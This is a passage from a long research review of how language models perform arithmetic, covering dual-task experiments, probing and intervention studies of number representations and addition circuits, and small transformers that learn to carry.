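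| The model does one task after the other | Reverse the order of the answers, or ask for one answer that depends on both tasks |
| The model mixes up digits from the two tasks | Look for digits from the second task in the wrong answers |
| The second task is too easy or too hard | Adjust it to the model's accuracy on that task alone |

A longer prompt can reduce performance even if the second task is trivial. Dai and Fan also ran their experiment on three open-weight models. In Qwen3.6-35B, the two controls, the printed grid and the reading question, roughly halved counting capacity, as much as most of the real loads did. In gpt-oss-20b, neither control lowered it.

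A formatting rule can act as a second task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models school mathematics problems together with a rule such as writing everything in capitals or ending with a certain phrase. Accuracy on single problems fell from 93.3% to 85.9% in o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 94.4% to 83.3% in Llama-3.3-70B. The models wrote out their reasoning rather than answering directly. The paper also reports a fall from 93% to 27% in o4-mini, but this compares one problem without a formatting rule to three problems in one prompt with a rule, so much of the fall may come from the extra problems. Mittal also took the last number in a reply to be the answer, so a correct solution would count as wrong if the format put another number at the end.

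An experimenter who scores only one task can easily miss that a model is neglecting the other. With the grid rule, Claude Sonnet 5 counted about as well as it did in the controls but got only 65% of the grids right, even though Dai and Fan had set the grids' size at 60% of what it could handle alone. It also wrote about 800 reasoning tokens per reply in this condition and almost none in the controls, so the conditions differed in more than the load.

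Discarding the trials where the model failed the second task, as Emura and Sugawara did, does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a model gets both tasks right in 60 of 100 trials, only the sum right in 20 and only the sentence right in 20. It understands 80% of the sentences, but after the experimenter discards the 20 trials with wrong sums, its score falls to 60 out of 80, or 75%. No trials are discarded in the condition without sums, so the second task appears more harmful than it is. The bias is small when a model gets 99% of the sums right, but it could matter for GPT-4o's 30-digit sums. It is safer to report all the trials, including how often the model got both tasks right.

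Digits in the second task are a particular risk in arithmetic experiments. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found that small models tend to copy the last number they have seen. When a worked solution ended in a wrong number, the Qwen and Llama models gave that number as their answer more than 90% of the time, and the Gemma model did so 57% of the time. When the researchers cut the solution off before its final number, Qwen's accuracy rose by 32 points. If a second task puts new digits close to the answer, a model may fail because it copies them, even if it had no trouble calculating.

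The last check in the table concerns the size of the load. Dai and Fan left GPT-5.6 Terra out of their analysis because its grids had shrunk to between one and five regions, which is too small to be much of a load. The row and grid tasks were too hard for the open-weight models, which solved at most 7% of them. A model that can't do the second task may not be attempting it, so its performance on the first task is weak evidence about interference.

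### An experiment on carrying

None of these studies varied whether the sums required a carry, although the human theory makes its clearest prediction about carrying. If a model has to hold the carry in some limited store, a second task that uses the same store should interfere more with sums that require a carry than with sums that don't. A study could test this by pairing both types of sum with each of two kinds of second task.

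Each prompt starts with a short list, either of digits (4, 7, 1, 9, 7, 3) or of words (fox, hen, cow, pig, hen, cat). A sum follows, with or without a carry. The model must give the answer to the sum if an item appears twice in the list and reply "none" otherwise. It therefore has to check the list before it can output the first digit of the answer, and it can't postpone either task. The reply is a single number or word, so the second task does not lengthen it.

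In the control condition, the prompt contains the same list but also states whether an item appears twice, so the model does not have to check. In the other condition, a sentence of the same length says only that there may be a repeat. The loss from the second task is then

loss = accuracy on sums when told − accuracy on sums when checking

Each sum with a carry should have the same answer as a sum without one. For example, 239 + 148 and 234 + 153 both equal 387. No column should sum to 9, because such columns are hard for some models even without a carry. Many models will make enough errors only on longer numbers. The lists come before the sum so that the last digits the model reads belong to the sum. The experimenter should also check that each word and each digit is one token.

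Five hypotheses predict different patterns of loss. The figures, in percentage points, are invented:

| Hypothesis | Words, no carry | Words, carry | Digits, no carry | Digits, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two tasks do not compete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any second task interferes with any sum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking digits interferes with any sum | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Carrying needs a general store | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
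| Carrying needs a store for digits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last hypothesis is the only one of the five that predicts an interaction between the carry and the type of list:

(digits, carry − digits, no carry) − (words, carry − words, no carry)

This is 10 points in the last row and 0 in all the others. Detecting it takes many problems, because the calculation combines eight accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If the model gets about 80% of sums right, the experiment needs roughly 1,000 scored sums in each of the eight conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. Half of the lists contain no repeat and so give no sum to score, so the experiment needs about 16,000 prompts in total. Using the same sums with every list would reduce this number, because a model tends to fail on the same sums each time.

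An interaction measured in percentage points can arise just because sums with a carry are harder to begin with, so it should also appear in the log odds of a correct answer. The experimenter should report how often the model wrongly replied "none" in each condition, because those errors measure performance on the list. If the digits alone cause confusion, accuracy will be lower with digit lists than with word lists even when the model doesn't have to check the lists.

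If the model's accuracy doesn't drop in any condition, the list may have been too easy. The experimenter can then lengthen the lists until the model begins to make mistakes on them. If its sums are still as accurate as in the control condition, the model most likely handles the list and the sum separately, which it could do by processing different positions in parallel.

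## What probing and intervention find inside models

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look for its strategy directly, rather than inferring it from the model's answers as in the experiments described so far. Most of them have studied single operations on small numbers, often with one-token answers, so that the whole calculation takes place in one forward pass. Their accounts of how models add differ from one another, and none closely resembles the column method.

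### Numbers as positions on circles

Language models seem to store numbers on circles, with periods that suit the decimal system. A clock dial is a similar circle with a period of 12 hours, so its hour hand points the same way at 2:00 and at 14:00.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found one circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The digit t lies at the point

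(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. Levy and Geva trained probes to find these points in the models' internal states for 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Similar probes for digits in base 9 or base 11 managed only 7% to 12%, and probes that put the whole number on one large circle failed almost every time.

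Llama's mistakes had suggested that it represents numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if a single digit had gone wrong. A noisy estimate of the total would more often be off by 1 or 2.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the circles by giving it problems such as 375 + 0 and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle. The opposite of 7 is 2, so the model should answer 325. It gave the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable change to a straight-line representation of the number worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably also uses information about the number that this intervention doesn't change.

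Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 additions of the numbers 0 to 99. They described each number a by nine values:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To test whether a helix describes how GPT-J represents numbers, researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal state at that number with the helix's value for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, this raised the score 86% as much as inserting the model's real state for the right number. A replacement built from nine values based on powers of the number raised it only 37% as much. The helix worked less well for division by 5 and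 multiplication by 1.5, so models may represent numbers in other ways for those tasks.

The two studies describe different circles for the tens. The numbers 36 and 39 share a point on Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, but are about 11 degrees apart on a circle with period 100. A model that adds tens digits separately needs a carry from the units, whereas adding angles on the period-100 circle needs none. For 36 + 59, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

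### The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by combining angles in this way, which they call the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention copies the helices of both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Finding that a model represents the sum as a helix is only weak evidence that it added by rotation. Any strategy that gets the right answer has to end with some representation of it, and if the model represents all numbers as helices, it will represent the answer as a helix too. Evidence about how the model computes the sum has to come from the components that compute it.

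Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for those components in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons (single units of an MLP layer) in layer 18 that divide into groups, each of which adds on a circle with its own period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account of the same work by the interpretability company where much of it took place, uses 6 + 8 as an example and gives the calculation for periods 2, 5 and 10. The table adds the other periods that the researchers found:

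| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum | Numbers up to 100 with that remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, … 99 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, … 94 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34, 54, 74, 94 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 64 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The model computes all the rows at once. Periods 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit but can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 94, so the tens have to come from the circles with larger periods. In this account, the model doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as column addition does for 6 + 8.

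The circle with period 100 could in principle identify the answer by itself, but 14 and 15 are less than 4 degrees apart on it, so a small error would confuse them. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse.

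The researchers discovered the module while studying questions like "What month is six months after August?". Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about a different month, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from months to sums instead, the model answered with the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never with a month. It also gave different numbers when the month questions had sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September, so at this layer it had computed the sum but not yet the month.

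The 60% figure refers to answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The circles would explain this error, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all six.

Switching off the 28 neurons cut Llama's accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 cut it only to 86%. This is strong evidence that the 28 neurons account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. It does not show that they can add without the other layers, which were left intact. Most of the errors in the second test were on sums of two large numbers, and the researchers may have missed some neurons with long periods.

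Feucht and colleagues also changed the answers by changing the circles directly, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The module may also be specific to this model.

### Many partial rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied similar models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) but reached a different conclusion. They argue that many neurons each apply a rule of thumb that narrows the answer down, and that the models neither follow one general procedure nor recall whole answers.

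When a model calculates 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron that is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as the first number being even. No single neuron identifies 158, but the model outputs it because more of the active neurons support it than any other number.

For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. A program compared the problems that activated each neuron with lists of problems that fit a particular rule, such as "the result ends in 4", and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on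 other problems. The drop was only partial, which makes sense if several rules support each answer.

On problems the model got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on problems it got right. A shortage of rules was not the cause, because the problems it got wrong matched slightly more rules. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

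Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking at activity patterns, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise. They also studied only models that can put several digits in one token, and say that a model with one token per digit might work differently.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, one for the sum's rough size and one for its exact last digit. On the first path, a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another for sums near 92. On the second, a component for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 activates one for sums that end in 5. The correct sum, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

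The component for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It helps to complete years, and it was also active in a table of astronomical measurements. There, the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, given that the previous periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 was wrong even about the calculation that had just produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude made this claim, and they found the same two paths.

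### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about wording. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 4 can be described both as applying a rule of thumb and as marking one position on a circle with period 10. Claude's path for the last digit has the same function as that circle. Its path for rough size could correspond to the straight line in the helix, to a large circle, or to rules about ranges.

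Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so differences between the models can't explain the rest of their disagreement. The open question is whether one procedure handles all sums or many independent rules each handle some of them. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

Range rules offer the best test of whether rules and circles really differ. If an experiment uses only sums below 100, a neuron on a circle with period 100 is active over one continuous range, so it looks like a range rule. With larger numbers, the neuron on the circle would respond to results between 150 and 180 and again between 250 and 280, while a range rule would respond to only one of those ranges. Nikankin and colleagues describe their example neuron as responding to results from 150 to 180, which suggests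 that circles with periods up to 100 do not fully explain how models handle three-digit numbers.

The accounts also cover different numbers of layers, with Feucht and colleagues concentrating on one and Nikankin and colleagues on 16. Llama could use circles to add numbers in layer 18 and still rely on many other rules to select the final answer.

### When the answer forms

Several studies found that the answer forms a little past the middle of the model. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Nikankin and colleagues could use a probe to read the answer accurately from layer 16 onwards. The addition module of Llama 3.1 8B is in layer 18. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the helix for the sum forms in layers 14 to 18.

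In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". They used the logit lens, which they call early decoding, to read the model's predictions after every attention and MLP layer in its 44 layers. Numbers became noticeably more probable from about layer 9, so the early layers seem to establish that the output should be a number. By layer 28, some predictions were roughly the right size. For large sums, the correct answer appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in the last layer. When all the numbers were below 100, it appeared as early as layer 26 and was the top prediction by about layer 34.

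Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use a different mechanism for easier problems. However, a probe trained by Nikankin and colleagues could read answers up to 1,000 halfway through another model, so part of the delay for large sums may come from the logit lens, which can miss answers in early layers. Experimenters who use the settling layer to measure difficulty should therefore compare it with results from a trained probe.

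Baeumel and colleagues also found that attention and MLP layers have different roles. The original numbers often appeared as the top prediction after an attention layer but never after an MLP layer, which suggests that attention brings the numbers to the final position and the MLP layers combine them. Interventions supported the claim about attention. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 14 with its output for the same problem with the plus sign changed to a minus, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 percentage points. GPT-2 XL, which can hardly add, showed no such division of roles.

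### The same problem in digits and in words

Llama uses the same module for months and numbers, but models do not always reuse their arithmetic so well. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Half of the problems involved a carry.

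For each model and format, they looked for the circuit, meaning the components that the model relies on for the task. They compared prompts such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, estimated how strongly each MLP unit pushed the model towards one answer over the other, and kept the top 1% of units. The overlap is the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that belong to either:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
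|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two circuits of 100 units each with an overlap of 0.145 would share about 25 units, while two random circuits of that size would share about one. Models whose circuits for digits and English overlapped more were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish and not significant in Italian. Among problems written in words, a model tended to use its digit circuit more on the ones it solved.

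The overlap is weak evidence about strategy. de Varda and colleagues point out that they can tell whether two formats use the same units, but not what those units compute. The two prompts differ only in the sign, so some of the units may only detect whether it is plus or minus. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's uncertainty about its answer predicted accuracy as well as the circuit did in English, and better in the other languages. The low overlaps still give experimenters a reason for caution, because a carry effect in word problems may come from components that the model hardly uses for problems in digits.

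### Readable values that a model may not use

A probe can recover a value that the model has not computed if that value is easy to compute from the input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) tested this with a small model that received numbers in base 8. Probes recovered a carry and the remainder after division by 16 perfectly from an untrained copy of the network, and even from the input digits alone. Their success on the trained model therefore did not show that it had learned to compute either value.

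*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which covers three models, tested 1,620 combinations of a quantity and a place in the model. Probes could read the quantity in 89% of them. Many of these quantities depend on the same digits, so a probe for one may be detecting another.

A circular or periodic pattern in a model's representation of numbers does not alone show that the model can tell one remainder from another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that many language models develop periodic patterns for numbers, but that these patterns persisted under training conditions that made it harder for probes to read the remainders. Even when probes can read the remainders, the model may lack a general method. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers despite better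 internal access to remainders.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer that solved 99.83% of new arithmetic problems. Probes could read the intermediate results of the obvious step-by-step solution, but when the researchers traced the route that influenced the output, it did not carry those results. The model mostly processed its three inputs separately and combined them late. The probe results alone would have wrongly suggested that it followed the step-by-step solution.

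### Simple steps before the written reasoning

Kudo and colleagues reversed a prominent conclusion because of a problem with their probes. In Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, they gave models problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

and asked whether the models already knew B = 5 before they began to write out their reasoning. Probes could read B at that stage with 99.7% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, but A with only 54.7%. The researchers concluded that models solve simple steps before the written reasoning and harder ones during it.

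All the values were single digits, which leaves only 110 possible expressions, such as 2 + 3 or 7 − 4. Each would appear many times in 10,000 training examples, so a probe could learn to map 2, 3 and a plus sign to 5 even if the model had stored only the digits and the sign.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) made sure that no expression in the training examples also appeared in the test. The probe's accuracy before the written reasoning fell from 99.7% to 50.5% for B and from 54.7% to 17.9% for A. During the written reasoning, it reached 100% for both. Kudo and colleagues now conclude that models calculate even the simple steps while writing.

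The intervention results fit the new conclusion but are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Replacing the internal states at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on the value of B that Qwen later wrote. But the written reasoning repeats "B = 2 + 3" before giving the value, and the researchers kept that text fixed. Qwen could therefore have calculated B from the repeated equation, whether or not it had already calculated B earlier. The probe's 50.5% accuracy is also still far better than guessing, so the probe could detect some information about B before the reasoning began.

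### A re-test with swapped values

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested what probes detect at the end of the prompt. A digit copied from the question leaves a trace there, as does an irrelevant number or a colour word. A probe that seems to read B may therefore be reading the digits in B's equation.

Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B similar problems to answer directly, with no written reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read B with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. To find out whether the model uses B at this stage, Merin swapped internal states between pairs of problems with the same answer, such as

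A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 and A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2

Both problems give A = 6, but B is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. Suppose the model computes B when it reads the equation and carries the result forward. Replacing the states after the equation in the first problem with those from the second should then make the model combine 1 with 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems.

Merin replaced the states in every layer at all five positions between B's equation and the position where the answer forms. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of 1,000 pairs. When Merin instead replaced the states at the digit that differed between the two equations, the model gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90%. This shows that the method can detect a value the model uses. Qwen apparently goes back to the original digits when it answers and does not carry B forward by itself, as the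 2026 conclusion of Kudo and colleagues implies.

Pairs with the same answer can't show whether the model carries forward A, the finished answer. Merin therefore repeated the swap with pairs whose answers differed. The model gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of these pairs, mostly because of the state at the equals sign just before the answer. This is above zero but below the 10% threshold Merin had set in advance for a clear result, so the model may sometimes start on the answer slightly early. For problems with written reasoning, Merin's tests could not settle whether the model holds B before it starts to write.

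The same model does use an intermediate result in another task. When Qwen is asked for the capital of a city's country, it has to identify the country without naming it. Probes could read the country almost perfectly at the last token of the prompt, but replacing the whole state there, up to layer 20, with the state from a prompt about another country did not change the answer. Making the same replacement at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of cases. The probe's success at the last token did not indicate that the model was using the country at a different position.

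A probe can also fail to detect information that is present. Merin's ordinary probes read one digit with at most 52% accuracy, even after training on more than 45,000 questions, although the model had demonstrably copied that digit from the question. Comparing prompts that were identical except for that digit raised the accuracy to between 79% and 96%. The low scores for the units digit in the lookahead experiments are therefore weak evidence that the information was missing.

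## Where behaviour and internal evidence agree and where they part

A probe can detect a quantity that a model does not use, and the same errors can fit several strategies. Researchers can test how reliable each kind of evidence is by using it to infer the strategy of a system whose procedure is already known, then checking the inference against that procedure.

### A network built to carry

Lozano Iglesias, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a curriculum for neural networks to simulate symbolic arithmetic*, built a neural network that adds two-digit numbers by the method schools teach. It is not a language model. One module finds the last digit of the sum of two digits, a second determines whether that sum produces a carry, and a third, the decision module, combines the results. For 35 + 47, the first two modules turn 5 + 7 into a 2 and a carry, and 3 + 4 into a 7 with no carry.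 They also process the mismatched pairs 3 + 7 and 5 + 4, so the decision module has to learn which results to ignore.

There are 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Lozano Iglesias and colleagues trained the network on 9,808 of them and tested it on the other 192, which Klein and colleagues had given to people. The test crossed carrying with size, with 48 problems of each type:

| | No carry | Carry |
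|---|---|---|
| Small (sum below 40) | 4 + 3 | 17 + 19 |
| Large (sum between 60 and 100) | 25 + 62 | 38 + 47 |

The researchers compared two kinds of training, each with a million practice problems. In step-by-step training, the first two modules learned single-digit sums before the decision module learned to combine them. In all-at-once training, the three modules learned together. Only the step-by-step networks learned to add. Like people, these networks made significantly more errors on problems with a carry (p = 0.006) and on large problems (p < 0.001), averaged across 100 networks.

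The all-at-once networks never learned to add, so comparing them with the step-by-step networks does not show that human-like effects depend on human-like teaching. The two methods also differed in more than the order of learning, because step-by-step training gave the modules the correct units digit and carry for each pair of digits, while all-at-once training gave them only the final answer.

The average also includes ten networks that began with random weights of up to 1 and ten that began with weights of up to 50, so some may have learned much more than others by the time of the test. As in Siegler's study of children, the average may not describe any single case.

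After the decision module had trained for 600 batches, an experimenter who inferred a carrying step from the carry effect would be right. But the effect faded with further training. Errors with and without a carry became equally common after about 950 batches for large sums and 1,200 for small ones, even though the networks still had their carrying module. An experimenter who tested them then might wrongly conclude that they do not carry.

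The size effect is harder to interpret. To imitate everyday life, the researchers trained the network more often on small sums, making the frequency of each problem proportional to e^(−sum/100). A problem with a sum of 20 came up 1.8 times as often as one with a sum of 80, and Lozano Iglesias and colleagues suggest that this may explain the effect. The procedure could also contribute. If the decision module multiplied the tens digit by 0.93 instead of 1 and then rounded, a 3 would become 2.79 and round back to 3, but an 8 would become 7.44 and round to 7. Training the network equally often on all sums would show how much of the effect remains.

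The decision module can't handle cascading carries, but the test can't reveal this design flaw because all its sums are below 100. The module only multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights and adds them up. No set of weights can turn a tens sum of 9 with a carry of 1 into a 0, as 46 + 57 = 103 requires, while still turning 9 with no carry, or 8 with a carry, into a 9.

### Carrying neurons in small transformers

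Ordinary transformers have no component designed for carrying, so researchers have to look for the parts that learn to do it. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on three-digit sums until they made no errors. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the MLP layer adds it.

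When Kruthoff switched off about 86 of the 128 neurons in the last MLP layer, one of the models still got every sum without a carry right but got every sum with a carry wrong. Its wrong answers were the ones you get by leaving out the carry. With the most important attention head in the second layer switched off instead, the models still added carries where they belonged, but often added them elsewhere too.

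This is strong evidence for a carrying step. Experiments based on error rates could not have found it, because the intact models make no errors.

The evidence from larger models is much weaker. Llemma 7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, got 87% of 1,000 four-digit sums right, and 64% of its mistakes involved carrying. Its internal states also differed between columns that receive a carry and columns that do not. Switching off two attention heads cut its accuracy to 30%, but these heads bring together the digits of each column, so the result does not isolate a carrying step.

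### Teaching a transformer with human methods

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, asked whether methods that help people also help a transformer. They started with a one-layer model that failed at long multiplication and division. They then tried writing the answer with the units first, writing out intermediate steps, and adding layers, which they compare to greater mental capacity in people. These are the accuracies for some of the combinations:

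| Change | Long multiplication | Long division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Units first | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Written steps | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| More layers, units first | 99.9% | 30.1% |
| More layers, written steps | 99.3% | 100% |

With all three changes, multiplication reached 100%. Writing the units first helped multiplication, which people also start from the right, but only when combined with another change. It harmed division, which people start from the left.

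Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers and people may share cognitive processes in arithmetic, but the results are weak evidence for this. Any system that writes one digit at a time benefits from starting with the digits that depend least on the others. The results therefore reflect the nature of multiplication and division more than how the model does them.

The same study has better evidence about procedure from a model that multiplies long numbers by a single digit. Switching off one of its three attention heads mainly harmed the basic products, switching off another mainly harmed carrying, and switching off the third mainly harmed cascading carries. The models also learned these skills in that order.

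Qiu and colleagues conclude from maps of the model's attention that it uses only three neighbouring columns of digits when adding, which is too few for long cascades of carries. A model with this limit would have to guess on about 2% of random five-digit sums, and so would get about 1% wrong. The version with two attention heads came close to that, with 1.3% wrong. But the version with three heads got only 0.1% wrong, and those with more heads got everything right, so their behaviour shows that the limit inferred from the attention maps can't apply to them.

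### Comparing the evidence for each design

Behavioural and internal evidence can confirm each other only if they come from the same model. Opedal and colleagues found that LLaMA2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 are not sensitive to carries, and the two addition paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku do not involve a carry. These findings seem to fit, but the four models may add differently from Haiku.

The table compares the two kinds of evidence within single models. Empty cells mean that there is no internal evidence to compare.

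| Design | Model | What behaviour suggested | What internal evidence showed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain carry contrast | Gemma-2-9B | Carries cause no difficulty | Neurons for the tens help pass a carry to the hundreds | No |
| Columns summing to 9 | Gemma-2-9B | The units influence the first digit | No neurons for the units at the first digit | No |
| Columns summing to 9 | Qwen3-4B | Errors come from an imprecise carry | Probes read the column sum more reliably than the carry | Partly |
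| Length | GPT-5 | Accuracy depends on how tokens divide the number | | |
| Length | Kruthoff's transformer | It can't add six-digit numbers after training on three | Carrying for longer numbers forms during training and then fades | Yes |
| Number comparison | Llama-3-8B | The ratio matters most | It represents large numbers closer together | Yes |
| Number comparison | Mistral-7B | The difference matters most | It represents large numbers closer together | No |
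| Second task | Claude Sonnet 5 | Following a chain of pointers disturbs counting | | |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are closed models, so outside researchers can't examine their internal states. Brauer and colleagues examined those of DeepSeek V3 while it processed filler, but that is a different model, and it had no second task.

Behaviour and internal evidence agree most convincingly on how models handle longer sums. Kruthoff found that a model trained on three-digit sums got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. About halfway through training, its accuracy on six-digit sums had been relatively high and all the parts needed for carrying were present, but it lost this ability as it specialised in three-digit sums. Briefly training the halfway version on 500 six-digit sums raised its six-digit accuracy to 94%, with tiny changes to its weights. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the original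 training also produced models that carried correctly on both lengths.

The agreement for number comparison in Llama-3-8B is weaker, because Mistral-7B has a similar representation but behaves differently. A test from psychology could help explain this. Lozano Iglesias and colleagues describe a finding by Nuerk and others that people compare 47 and 92 more slowly than 42 and 87, although the numbers in each pair are 45 apart. In the first pair, the smaller number has the larger units digit. If a language model shows the same effect, it is probably comparing the digits separately and not just placing whole numbers on a line. The test should also include pairs with matching ratios, since the two pairs above differ slightly in ratio.

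### Mechanisms that cause no errors

Gemma-2-9B made no first-digit errors on sums with a carry from the tens. Yet an intervention that Baeumel and colleagues added in the published version of their lookahead paper indicates that the model's tens neurons help pass that carry to the hundreds. Error rates show only where a procedure fails, so comparing them on sums with and without a carry cannot detect a step that works every time. The probability margin may still reveal such a step if the model is less confident about sums that need it.

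Llama 3 8B also makes almost no errors on three-digit sums with a carry, but its carrying mechanism is harder to find. In *Modular Arithmetic*, researchers replaced the activity of its units neurons during 347 + 231 = 578 with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then tended to answer 573, with only the units digit changed. Across sums without carries, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 33% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the digit.

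The researchers then copied the units neurons' activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry, into the model's run on 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The model must handle the carry at least partly elsewhere, so an experimenter who tested only these neurons could wrongly conclude that the model does not carry.

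### Effects of tokens and frequency

A behavioural effect can also be real without reflecting a step in the calculation. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was divisible by three, which *AI-rithmetic* links to how the model's tokens group digits. Someone who tested only 18-digit and 20-digit numbers might attribute the whole difference in accuracy to the two extra columns. The size effect in the network built by Lozano Iglesias and colleagues may likewise come from more training on small sums.

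If tokenization or the frequency of numbers in the training data explains why a model does worse on larger numbers, a search inside the model for a step that gets harder with larger numbers could find nothing, even though the behavioural result is correct. Ruling out these two explanations first takes less work than searching for such a step.

### Quantities that a model may not use

In Olmo 3, probes could read the carry about equally well after the first and last stages of later training. But Dalton's attempts to control the answer by changing the carry mostly failed. In one attempt, Dalton replaced the internal states at layer 27 for the eight tokens just before the model calculated a column. The answer never changed as predicted in 64 pairs, so a true success rate above about 5% is unlikely.

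Dalton acknowledges that this result does not prove that Olmo ignores the carry. The model may spread the information over several layers, or the experiment may have changed the wrong place. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows how much the method matters. Researchers tried to change a carry of 5 into a carry of 10 in a small transformer trained on multiplication. When they inserted the average state from many problems with the other carry, the digit changed as predicted in only about 10% of cases. When they matched the problems one by one, it changed as predicted in 85% to 95%. The average had mixed the effect of the carry with differences in the column sums. Dalton had already used matched pairs, so this mistake can't explain the failure in Olmo. But the successful experiment replaced the states in all layers, while Dalton's replaced them in only one.

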